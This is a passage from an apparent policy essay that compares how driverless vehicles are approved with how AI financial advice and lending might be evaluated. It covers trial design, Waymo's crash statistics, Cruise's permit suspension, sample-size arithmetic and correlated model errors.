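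Finally, experts disagree about what good advice is. Ross and Lo accept that reasonable advisers would choose different portfolios for the same client, and they and Fieberg and colleagues judged much the same behaviour in opposite ways. Using a model as the grader hides this disagreement but doesn't resolve it. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), finance professionals and experienced investors compared pairs of answers, and model graders preferred the same answer as they did 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If people preferred the AI's advice in 60% of pairs, a grader that disagreed with them at random in 21.3% of pairs would report about 56%. If its disagreements were not random, for example because it favoured longer answers, it could reverse the result.

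### What a fair trial would measure

A fair trial would randomly assign people who face a real decision, such as what to do with an old pension, to one of four groups. The first would see an authorised adviser, and the second would use an AI alone. The third would get advice that an AI had drafted and an adviser could change, which the King's researchers consider the most promising arrangement. The fourth would do whatever they would have done anyway. Leaving this group out would make the trial much less useful, because most people don't have an adviser. *Personal financial advice and portfolio quality* (Balakina, Bäckman and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data in which 25% of investors relied at least somewhat on friends, family and colleagues, nearly as many as the 27% who relied on advisers.

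Experts would grade the advice without knowing who had given it. Someone would first put every recommendation into the same plain format, because a chatbot's style is easy to recognise. At least two experts would grade each case separately, and the trial would publish how often they disagreed. For the grading, the trial could follow *ShiJianBench* (2026), a Chinese test of AI fund advisers. Its developers drafted scoring rules for compliance, accuracy and personalisation, had experts revise them, and compared several people's scores with each other before comparing them with an AI model's.

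Clients' ratings would be a poor measure of the quality of financial advice. In a 2025 user study, people trusted a chatbot with an extroverted personality more and were more satisfied with it, even though it gave worse advice.

To test consistency, some clients would return after a few months with their circumstances unchanged, and others would take the same facts to a second adviser. Trained actors could play these clients for the human advisers, as in the American audit study. They could also present the worst cases, which are too rare and too dangerous to wait for: a guaranteed pension that the client wants to cash in, an investment that is a fraud, or an expensive card debt that she doesn't mention unless asked. The trial would count false alarms about sound investments as well as missed dangers, and report each type of harm by severity. Detecting disasters that happen once in many thousands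 of cases would still require far larger samples.

Whether clients follow advice matters as much as its quality. Choukhmane and colleagues stress that they simulated people who follow the advice, who may be very different from people who only receive it. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments, with 1,176 participants and real payments, in which people followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a professional's, though most chose the professional when they could pick. Suppose a human adviser's recommendations are suitable 95% of the time and 40% of clients follow them, while an AI's are suitable 90% of the time and 60% follow them. If clients are equally likely to follow suitable and unsuitable advice, 54% of the AI's clients would follow suitable advice, compared with 38% of the human's, but 6% rather than 2% would follow unsuitable advice.

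| | Human adviser | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who act on suitable advice | 38% | 54% |
| Clients who act on unsuitable advice | 2% | 6% |
| Clients who do nothing | 60% | 40% |

The AI helps many more people but also harms three times as many. Choosing between them requires knowing how badly the 6% are harmed. The AI is probably better if those clients only hold too much cash for a year, but probably not if they have given up guaranteed pensions.

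The trial would also have to compare fees, interest on unpaid debts, tax and any guarantees lost. To keep luck from affecting the result, the researchers could test every client's portfolio in the same set of simulated markets instead of waiting for actual returns.

A trial like this might take two years, and the supplier would probably replace the model before the trial ended. The planted cases and the consistency checks are cheap enough to repeat on each new version. Bakshi and colleagues spent about $98 on model fees for their main audit and its checks. The slower part, in which clients decide what to do with the advice, would need repeating only if there was reason to think people had started to treat AI advice differently.

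## How are driverless vehicles approved?

A trial of AI financial advice would be slow because disasters are rare and suppliers keep changing the software. Road authorities have the same two problems with driverless vehicles. They ask for much more evidence before launch than most financial regulators do, but no practical amount of test driving can show that a driverless car will kill fewer people than human drivers do. They therefore let vehicles onto the road in stages and keep the power to remove them.

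The car industry grades automation in levels. At Level 2, which many new cars offer, a person must stay alert and ready to take over. At Level 4 the system does all the driving under certain conditions and nobody has to supervise it. The robotaxis of Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, are at Level 4. Cars that can drive themselves anywhere, at Level 5, do not yet exist, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body.)

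### Approval before sale, or self-certification

In Europe and the UK, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a new kind of vehicle. An authority checks the design against technical rules and issues a certificate that covers every vehicle built to that design. Under US federal law, manufacturers instead certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA can test the vehicles later, investigate defects and order a recall.

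The federal standards cover things like brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well software must drive. A company can therefore fit its driving system to an ordinary car without first proving to NHTSA that the system can handle a busy junction. If the system turns out to have a fault, the company may carry out the recall by sending a software update to every car overnight.

Some states also require their own permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Other states require much less.

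| | Before launch | If the vehicle proves unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| UK, under its 2024 Act | The government approves the vehicle type and authorises it to drive itself | The government can restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
| US federal law | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | NHTSA investigates and can order a recall |
| California | The state issues permits in stages | The state can suspend the permits |

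Approval can keep a bad design off the road, but only if someone can tell that it is bad from the evidence available beforehand. Self-certification provides evidence from real traffic sooner, at some risk to the people in that traffic. California's permits are a compromise, since a company must qualify for each stage based on its record in the previous one.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a "self-driving test". A vehicle passes if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. To judge safety, ministers must use a statement of principles that aims for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes careful and competent driving as the existing legal benchmark for people.

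Requiring a driverless vehicle to match a careful and competent driver is stricter than requiring it to match the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles published on June 17, proposed to require only equivalence with a careful and competent driver, although the Automated Vehicles Act would let ministers ask for more. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. The government replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that a stricter British rule would delay vehicles that were already safer than the average driver. The argument about measurement is the stronger one, though it is also hard to measure whether a vehicle matches a careful and competent driver.

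The government also rejected a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British fleets will be too small for some years to show whether they have met one, police collision records are unreliable in some areas, and the results would arrive long after the decision to authorise. The draft instead lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour that an assessor can observe. A vehicle should, for example, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and respond to emergency services. It should also not disproportionately increase the risk to any group, so fewer injured drivers could not make up for more injured cyclists.

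The Act is only partly in force. In *Driverless vehicles on British roads* (2026), Jones Day expects the full regime to apply from late 2027, with permits for passenger services available earlier so that companies can run pilots.

A similar standard will soon apply much more widely. On June 24, 2026, the United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The January draft required a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful person, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The regulation, number 185, covers cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that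 tracks vehicle rules. It has not yet taken effect, and the British government expected it to do so in early 2027.

The UN regulation works through type approval, which the United States does not use. A companion Global Technical Regulation is meant for a wider group of countries, but each would have to put it into its own law, as Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains.

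### From application to the road

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in Bristol starts by stating the operating domain, which is the set of conditions under which the system may work on its own. This might be the streets inside a ring road, at up to 40 miles per hour, in any weather except snow and thick fog. Under the draft British principles, the taxi must recognise these limits and have a way to respond when it may be about to exceed them. If thick fog comes down during a trip, the taxi has to detect it and stop somewhere safe. A company can also narrow its domain after launch. In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities while it improved how its cars dealt with construction sites, according to the Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

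The next step is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for this use. One claim in it might be that a taxi travelling at 30 miles per hour will stop in time if a child runs out 25 metres ahead. At that speed the taxi covers 13.4 metres a second and needs about 12.8 metres to brake to a stop on a dry road. If the system reacts in half a second, the taxi travels another 6.7 metres before braking, so it stops after 19.5 metres. A human driver who took a second and a half to react would need about 33 metres and would hit the child.

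The company would support the claim with recorded reaction times from simulations, a test track and real streets. An assessor would ask whether the half-second reaction time still holds at night and in the rain. She would also ask what happens if a child appears from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead. The taxi could stop in time only if it had already slowed down, as a careful driver would have.

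Assessors also audit the company's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding hazards, approving new software and dealing with incidents. For example, they might check who assessed a fault that an engineer reported, who fixed it, and whether the company released the software before the fix was ready. UN News (2026) reports that the safety management system must cover the whole life of the driving system.

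Testing under the companion UN text combines simulation, track tests and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The company must show that its simulator is credible, which it can do by repeating its track tests in the simulator. If the real taxi needs 19.5 metres to stop and the simulated one needs 17, the simulator makes the taxi look safer than it is. British officials have also adapted the framework that examiners use to test learner drivers, initially to assess vehicles for pilot schemes.

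A UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs records that the draft rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This lets the rules cover both a taxi in Bristol and a lorry on a motorway. But two authorities could disagree about the same safety case, and much depends on whether their staff can find the weak point in an argument written by the company's own engineers.

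Permission then comes in stages. The company can first run trials with a safety driver ready to take control. To remove the driver, it has to enter the government's pilot scheme, which opened to applications in spring 2026. Burges Salmon's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme* lists what a pilot needs: type approval or a special order for the vehicle, official listing as self-driving, and a further permit to carry passengers. A permit can last up to five years, but the first ones will run about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*.

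London's first robotaxi service used ordinary private hire licences instead of this route. Uber and the British company Wayve obtained the licences, which require a supervisor on every ride, in August (The Business Times, *Uber and Wayve win licences for supervised robotaxis in London*). *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that the driverless permit was still unused in early September. Local consent can involve more than crash risk. *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) includes congestion, accessibility and passengers' personal safety among the criteria for agreeing to a service.

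Once the Bristol taxis are running, the company must keep its safety reports up to date and notify the authorities immediately of safety incidents, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated vehicles government launches self-driving pilot scheme*. Under the full regime, a named company will be responsible to the regulator for how each authorised vehicle drives, and ministers must report every year on the national fleet's safety.

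### Where 275 million miles comes from

Driverless cars are hard to test directly, by driving them and counting deaths, because road deaths are rare relative to the miles people drive. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of a fatal failure in every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability that it drives *n* miles without such a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *p*, a tester needs enough miles to bring this probability down to 5%:

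(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

The last step works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So after *n* miles without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The same rule of thumb applies to a financial chatbot's test conversations.

Kalra and Paddock applied this to the human death rate in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. Three divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The 50 Bristol taxis, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would take almost 140 years.

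That is the easiest version of the test because it assumes nobody dies. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive to answer harder questions.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than people's, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
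| The rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as people's | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than people's, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the cars are only slightly safer than people, and gives a tester an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A bigger improvement is much easier to detect. If a car's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, about 580 million miles of driving would give an 87% chance of showing that it was lower. A large commercial fleet can drive that far, but only after a regulator has allowed it on the road.

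The formulas also assume that the car stays the same and that its failures are independent. Developers change the software often, and if the mileage count restarted with each release, no version would reach 275 million miles. A bad update could also cause the same failure in every car on the same day, just as a recession makes many borrowers default at once.

### What regulators use in place of deaths

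One substitute is to count less severe crashes. A fleet needs only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it injures no more people than human drivers do, about a seventieth of the distance needed for deaths. But the injury rate is evidence about deaths only if driverless cars have the same ratio of injuries to deaths as human drivers, who cause about 70 reported injuries for every death. A driverless car might avoid nearly all the small bumps in car parks and still fail badly in some unusual situation that people handle easily. Its injury rate would then understate its risk of killing someone.

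Simulation can test a vehicle in dangerous situations that may not occur in millions of miles of real driving. An engineer can simulate a child running out from behind a van 10,000 times, changing the light, the speed and the distance each time. But the results cover only the situations that somebody thought to simulate, and they depend on the simulated sensors failing in the same ways as real ones.

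Audits address the problem of changing software. If a company reliably tests each new version against the old one, a regulator has some reason to think that the miles driven by earlier versions are still evidence of the new version's safety. An audit cannot show how often the cars crash, since a company can follow sound procedures and still build an unsafe car.

These methods have different weaknesses, so together they provide stronger evidence than any one of them alone. Kalra and Paddock doubted that even the combination could prove the vehicles safe before launch. They recommended pilot programmes and rules that the authorities would revise as evidence came in. Britain is now trying roughly this approach.

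### Waymo's record

The best evidence from real roads comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published figures.

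| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, expected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. A count of 3 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 8.8, so even at the upper end Waymo would have had about 85% fewer serious crashes than expected. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions, which include those where another driver runs into the back of a Waymo.

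The total is now very close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it does not meet RAND's test, which allowed no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo says it doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

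The comparison is also limited because it leaves out freeways, the five areas get little snow, and Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of crashes that people never report to the police. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 700 instead of 1,024, but the reduction would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

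Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with human-driven cars, some of which are old. An insurance study that Waymo cites partly answers this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than drivers in general, so the age of the cars seems to explain little. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that such totals can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures and traffic jams.

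Waymo chose the method and did the calculations itself, but it publishes the data and has described the method in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The most useful outside check is a July 2026 study by IIHS, which covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

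Companies had reported incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, and IIHS researchers judged that only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads would have been reported to the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. A company with a worse record has less reason to disclose its mileage, so Waymo's results are weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

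Waymo's American figures also don't show that it would meet the British standard, because they compare it with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. If careful and competent drivers had half the average injury crash rate, Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than theirs, compared with 82% lower than the average. The draft British principles would also require any comparison to reflect unimpaired, attentive drivers in Great Britain, so Waymo would need more than its American figures.

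### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, to charge fares throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet. In October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

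On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and followed its usual procedure of pulling over. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet as it did so. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, Cruise showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the DMV learned about the dragging later from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, effective immediately. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test with a safety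 driver.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise employees had tried to play the whole video for regulators but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. Nobody from Cruise had told the regulators verbally that the car had dragged the woman. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The company later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report.

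Testing easily misses this kind of driving fault. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but the designers had not allowed for a person trapped under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software within about six weeks of the crash. Regaining the regulators' trust took much longer, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV could not quickly find out for itself what had happened, because the car's cameras and sensors held the best record and Cruise controlled them. The DMV had also granted the permits largely based on what Cruise said about its cars. Once officials believed that Cruise had left out the worst part of a crash, they had reason to doubt the rest of its evidence.

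## How much of the vehicle method works for finance?

Road authorities limit where a driverless car may go, ask for evidence, widen its permission in stages and keep the power to withdraw it. The argument for treating an automated lender or adviser the same way has four premises:

1. People already do the job with a known error rate, so there is a human baseline.
2. Somebody can see the system's failures and count them.
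3. The firm can state the conditions in which the system may work alone, and the system can tell when it has left them.
4. Performance in tests predicts performance in use.

A taxi in Bristol meets all four conditions fairly well. Consumer credit meets them in part, and personal advice does worse on nearly all of them, though some narrow kinds of advice come close to meeting them.

### Earlier comparisons

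*What ASIC, grappling with the lawless state of Australian robo advice* (2016), an article in the Australian trade publication AdviserVoice, criticised ASIC's guide for setting a low standard for robo-advisers and cited the tougher limits on driverless cars in the United States. AdviserVoice's sequel, *Are we there yet?* (2016), sorted digital advice into four levels of automation.

In *Driverless Cars, and the Prospect of Level 5 Automation in Banking* (Global Association of Risk Professionals, 2019), Tony Hughes applied the car industry's scale of automation to lending. He thought consumer credit had for several decades been at Level 3, where a driver must be ready to take over. A card issuer might automatically approve an applicant with a credit score of 820 and reject one with 590, but refer one with 680 to a person. A lender that used machine learning to decide the middling cases too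 would reach Level 4. He doubted that anyone would ever fully trust Level 5, because of recessions and sudden changes in how borrowers behave.

The most literal attempt to apply the vehicle method to finance is *An Engineering View of Regulating AI in Canada's Financial Institutions* (Rayside, Huang and Kapur, 2020), by an engineering professor and two students at the University of Waterloo. It takes NHTSA's voluntary guidance on automated driving and replaces the car terms with financial ones. "Test track" becomes "historical data", and "on-road" testing becomes testing in a live market with people monitoring it. Most of the text still makes sense, which suggests that much of the vehicle method is ordinary good engineering. But the paper leaves readers to define a "crash" in finance, which is most of the difficulty.

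### Is there a human baseline?

Lending models can be compared with human lenders where people still make the decisions. Hughes proposes a contest that the model wins if it makes fewer bad decisions than human lenders, measured by profits or credit losses. A lender could run this contest for small-business loans by giving the same applications to its model and its underwriters. Few underwriters still decide credit card applications, so the realistic baseline there is the scorecard that the new model would replace.

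Profits and losses also measure only how the lender fares. A model that refuses 200 people who would have repaid may still lose less money than the underwriters. The lender gives up some profit on those 200 loans, but the comparison doesn't count the harm to the applicants.

The FCA's last full count for advice is 11 years old, and the figure for pension transfers was far worse than the average. A newer count would help but would not settle what qualifies as an error. Hughes jokes that a Level 6 car would also choose the destination, which a financial adviser already does in part.

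Suppose the 58-year-old with three pensions is thinking of taking out £20,000 to help her daughter buy a flat, which would cut her own retirement income by about £1,000 a year. One careful adviser might support the plan and another might advise against it without either making a mistake, because the right answer depends on how much she values helping her daughter and how much a smaller income would worry her. Experts can still check whether the adviser asked about her other income, calculated the tax correctly and noticed a guarantee, so a human baseline is possible for those parts of the work. For the recommendation itself, graders can only judge whether it falls within the range that reasonable advisers would accept.

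### Can anyone see the failures?

A crash happens at a known time and place, and usually leaves a damaged car. A default is almost as clear, though it may come two years after the loan. But wrongful refusals are failures that a lender cannot see, because refused applicants leave no repayment record.

Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications, accepts 600 and refuses 400. Of the 600 borrowers, 30 default, a rate of 5%. The lender turned away 240 good borrowers if 40% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, and 360 if only 10% would have, but its records are identical in both cases.

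The lender could find out more by making small loans to a random 40 of the 400 refused applicants. If 12 of the 40 defaulted, the default rate among refused applicants would be between about 18% and 45%. At a loss of £500 per default, the experiment would cost £6,000. This is the closest thing in lending to a test drive. But the lender must accept losses on people it expects to default, and some of them will be left with a debt they can't repay.

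Bad advice can stay hidden for much longer. If a system tells a 30-year-old to pay £100 a month too little into her pension, and investments grow by 4% a year after inflation, she will have about £101,000 less at 67. She may never notice. If she does, she will have trouble separating the effect of the advice from the effects of 37 years of pay rises, job changes and market returns. The model will have been replaced long before then. Mills expects that when AI makes many small decisions for a customer over time, harm may occur before the customer notices.

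A regulator can avoid the delay by counting bad recommendations instead of bad outcomes, as the FCA did when it reviewed advisers' files. Experts could judge the pension advice within weeks. Such a review works only if the firm keeps good records and somebody looks for the right fault in them. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) praises Schwab's robo-adviser for documentation that lets regulators review the logic of its advice, although the service's cash holdings had cost Schwab $187 million three years earlier.

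### Can the firm bound the operating domain?

A lender can easily specify which loans a model may decide alone. It might allow unsecured loans of up to £5,000 over three years, for employees with at least a year in their job. The software can check all these conditions before it decides.

Economic conditions are harder to specify in the document. Hughes compares recessions to snowy roads and asks whether anyone would ride in a driverless car trained on a single snowstorm. A model trained on data since 2005 has data from the financial crisis, but that crisis is a poor guide to a recession that starts with high inflation, like the one in the early 1980s. A car can also detect snow as it falls, whereas a lender may learn that a recession has begun only after months of worsening figures, when it has already made thousands of loans that it cannot take back.

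Hughes thinks experienced people have an advantage here, but his evidence is weak. He recalls four recessions in his lifetime, three of them during his career, and stresses that each was different. A person with three examples may well be overconfident too. His other worry, a sudden change in the rules or in borrowers' habits, is a better argument for keeping people involved, because a person can read about a new law before it shows up in any data.

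Handing control to a person is easier in finance than in a vehicle. The driver of a Level 3 car must take over within seconds, while the applicant with a score of 680 can usually wait a few days for an underwriter. Rayside and colleagues point out that the handover is hard in vehicles because the vehicle keeps moving. They recommend that a financial system outside its domain fall back to a "minimal risk condition", such as passing the case to a person who is ready to take it.

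They also count the training data as part of the domain. If a lender trained its model only on employees, for example, the self-employed man who wants £9,000 for a car is outside the domain even if the form accepts his application. The firm should check regularly that the data still resemble the market, and plan how to retire the system when they no longer do.

This premise holds less well for advice, because whether the customer is inside the domain depends on facts that she holds. A taxi can detect fog with its sensors, but an automated savings adviser can learn that Hannah has a card debt with another bank, or is about to lose her job, only if it asks and she answers truthfully. A conversation about a savings account can also turn into one about divorce, and the system has to detect when the conversation has moved beyond what it is permitted to handle.

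### Do tests predict use?

Cars are tested in a world that mostly stays the same. As Hughes observes, a red light always means stop, while a pattern in lending data may not hold next year. Lending data can also change in response to the model. Once brokers learn that a lender's model favours applicants who have lived at one address for three years, more applications will include that claim, and the information will become somewhat less useful.

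If the default rate in a score band rises from 2% to 4%, a lender can see within a year or two that its tests were wrong. An advice firm gets much weaker evidence of such errors, and its customers differ from its testers. Choukhmane and colleagues found that a language model's recommendations varied with the user's financial literacy and earlier experience of AI, so a firm whose own staff write the test questions will probably get better advice in testing than its customers get.

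Using a second model to grade answers can add another error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had models grade one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The researchers recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge against answers known to be right.

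### Seventy-five cases or twenty

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that an automated adviser gives unsuitable advice in no more than 4% of cases. The 4% is invented, but it is close to the FCA's old count for human advisers. Dividing three by that rate (3 / 0.04) shows that the firm needs 75 independent cases with no faults, or about 119 if there is one fault. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 275 million miles for a driverless car, because unsuitable advice is much more common than fatal crashes.

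The test needs few cases, but it is imprecise. A very good system, with a true error rate of 1%, would get through 75 cases without a fault only 47% of the time. Testing 75 cases also gives almost no information about rare, disastrous errors. To show that a system makes customers lose a guaranteed pension in no more than one case in 10,000, the firm would need 30,000 faultless cases.

The larger problem is the word "independent". Survey statisticians have long known that interviewing ten people in one household tells them less than interviewing ten strangers. The correction is called the design effect, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's work in 1965. If every pair of *n* outcomes has the same correlation *r*, the outcomes carry as much information about the average as this many independent ones:

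effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Take 10,000 advice outcomes with a correlation of 0.05:

10,000 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.05) = 10,000 / 500.95 ≈ 20

Even a correlation of 0.05 between errors reduces 10,000 cases to the equivalent of about 20 independent ones. At a 4% error rate, that correlation means that if one client gets unsuitable advice, the probability that any other given client does too rises from 4% to 8.8%. A million cases would still be equivalent to only about 20, because the effective sample can never exceed 1/*r*. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula for people's ratings of AI answers. The same rearrangement gives the number of cases a firm needs for the equivalent of 75 independent ones.

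| Correlation between outcomes | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75 |
| 0.005 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 297 |
| 0.013 | 2,961 |
| 0.05 | No number is enough |

With an effective sample of 20 and no faults, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3 / 20, or 15%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using an effective sample in this kind of formula gives only a first approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation from the start.

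Whether the correlation matters depends on what the firm wants to know. If it picks clients at random and tests one fixed version of a model in one month, 75 faultless cases support a limit of 4% for that version, that month and clients like those. But the firm may want to know how the system will perform next year, after an update, a rise in interest rates or a change in who uses it. All 10,000 outcomes came from the same version in the same economy. If those shared conditions produce a correlation of 0.05, the 10,000 outcomes provide about as much information on next year's performance as 20 independent ones would.

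A firm that tests one widely used model should therefore spend its testing budget on varied cases. Suppose it arranges its 10,000 cases in 500 groups of 20, each with its own kind of client, wording, grader and simulated economy, so that outcomes are correlated only within a group. The divisor falls to 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, making the cases equivalent to about 5,100 independent ones. The firm can invent as many clients and wordings as it likes, but it can't collect 500 real recessions, and simulated recessions include only the conditions their designers thought to include.

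The effective sample size also depends on what is being estimated. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports an experiment on documents in which the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. So if a firm reports one effective sample size for both average suitability and rare, severe harm, that number is probably wrong for at least one of them.

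### When many firms share a model

If two advice firms use the same model, a client of one who asks the other for a second opinion may get the same error and trust it more.

Having firms use different models helps less than it should, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate the models, the more their errors agreed, even when different companies had built them. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and were answering exam questions, so the figure for financial advice could be quite different.

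Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Lending could work the same way. If one lender misjudges irregular incomes, the self-employed man can try another, but that won't help if they all make the same mistake. Mills warns that lenders with similar models could withdraw from the same group of customers together.

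This outcome is avoidable. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that equally accurate models often disagree about particular people, so lenders could in principle give the man several real chances. It also cites Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each individual firm and still leave society worse off. An individual lender has little reason to choose a different model for the sake of the applicants it refuses.

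For investment advice, shared errors can move the market. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI agents that manage money for many clients through a few underlying models. With one provider as dominant as ChatGPT is among chatbots, the agents' opinions were equivalent to those of about two independent investors, and perfect diversity among providers would have raised this only to 3.5. These shared opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another, but market-wide falls deepened because the agents followed the same automatic rules for selling after losses. Combined, varying those rules, spreading trades over several days and capping the proportion of trading done by agents cut the worst falls the agents caused by 63%, while spreading clients over more providers had no effect on them. This is one researcher's simulation, but it suggests that a regulator should look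 at agents' automatic selling rules as well as the models they use.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that a measure of how alike two models are depends on what one expects from "independent" models and on which models and questions one includes. Two advisers that both tell clients to pay off expensive debts first agree because the advice is right. A regulator that limited correlation would therefore have to say which kinds of agreement count against a firm.

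### Can't the firm just pay the money back?

The best argument for being more lenient with finance than with cars is that a firm can repay lost money, but nobody can undo a pedestrian's injury or death. If a robo-adviser puts a client in the wrong fund and she loses £6,000, the firm can pay her £6,000 plus interest. A regulator could then accept a higher error rate, let useful systems launch sooner and rely on compensation for the mistakes. This would also suit customers. In the Yonder/FCA survey, as Mondaq's *Report Issued By The Mills Review* (2026) summarises it, protection if something goes wrong mattered most to whether people would use AI for their finances, ahead of evidence that it is accurate.

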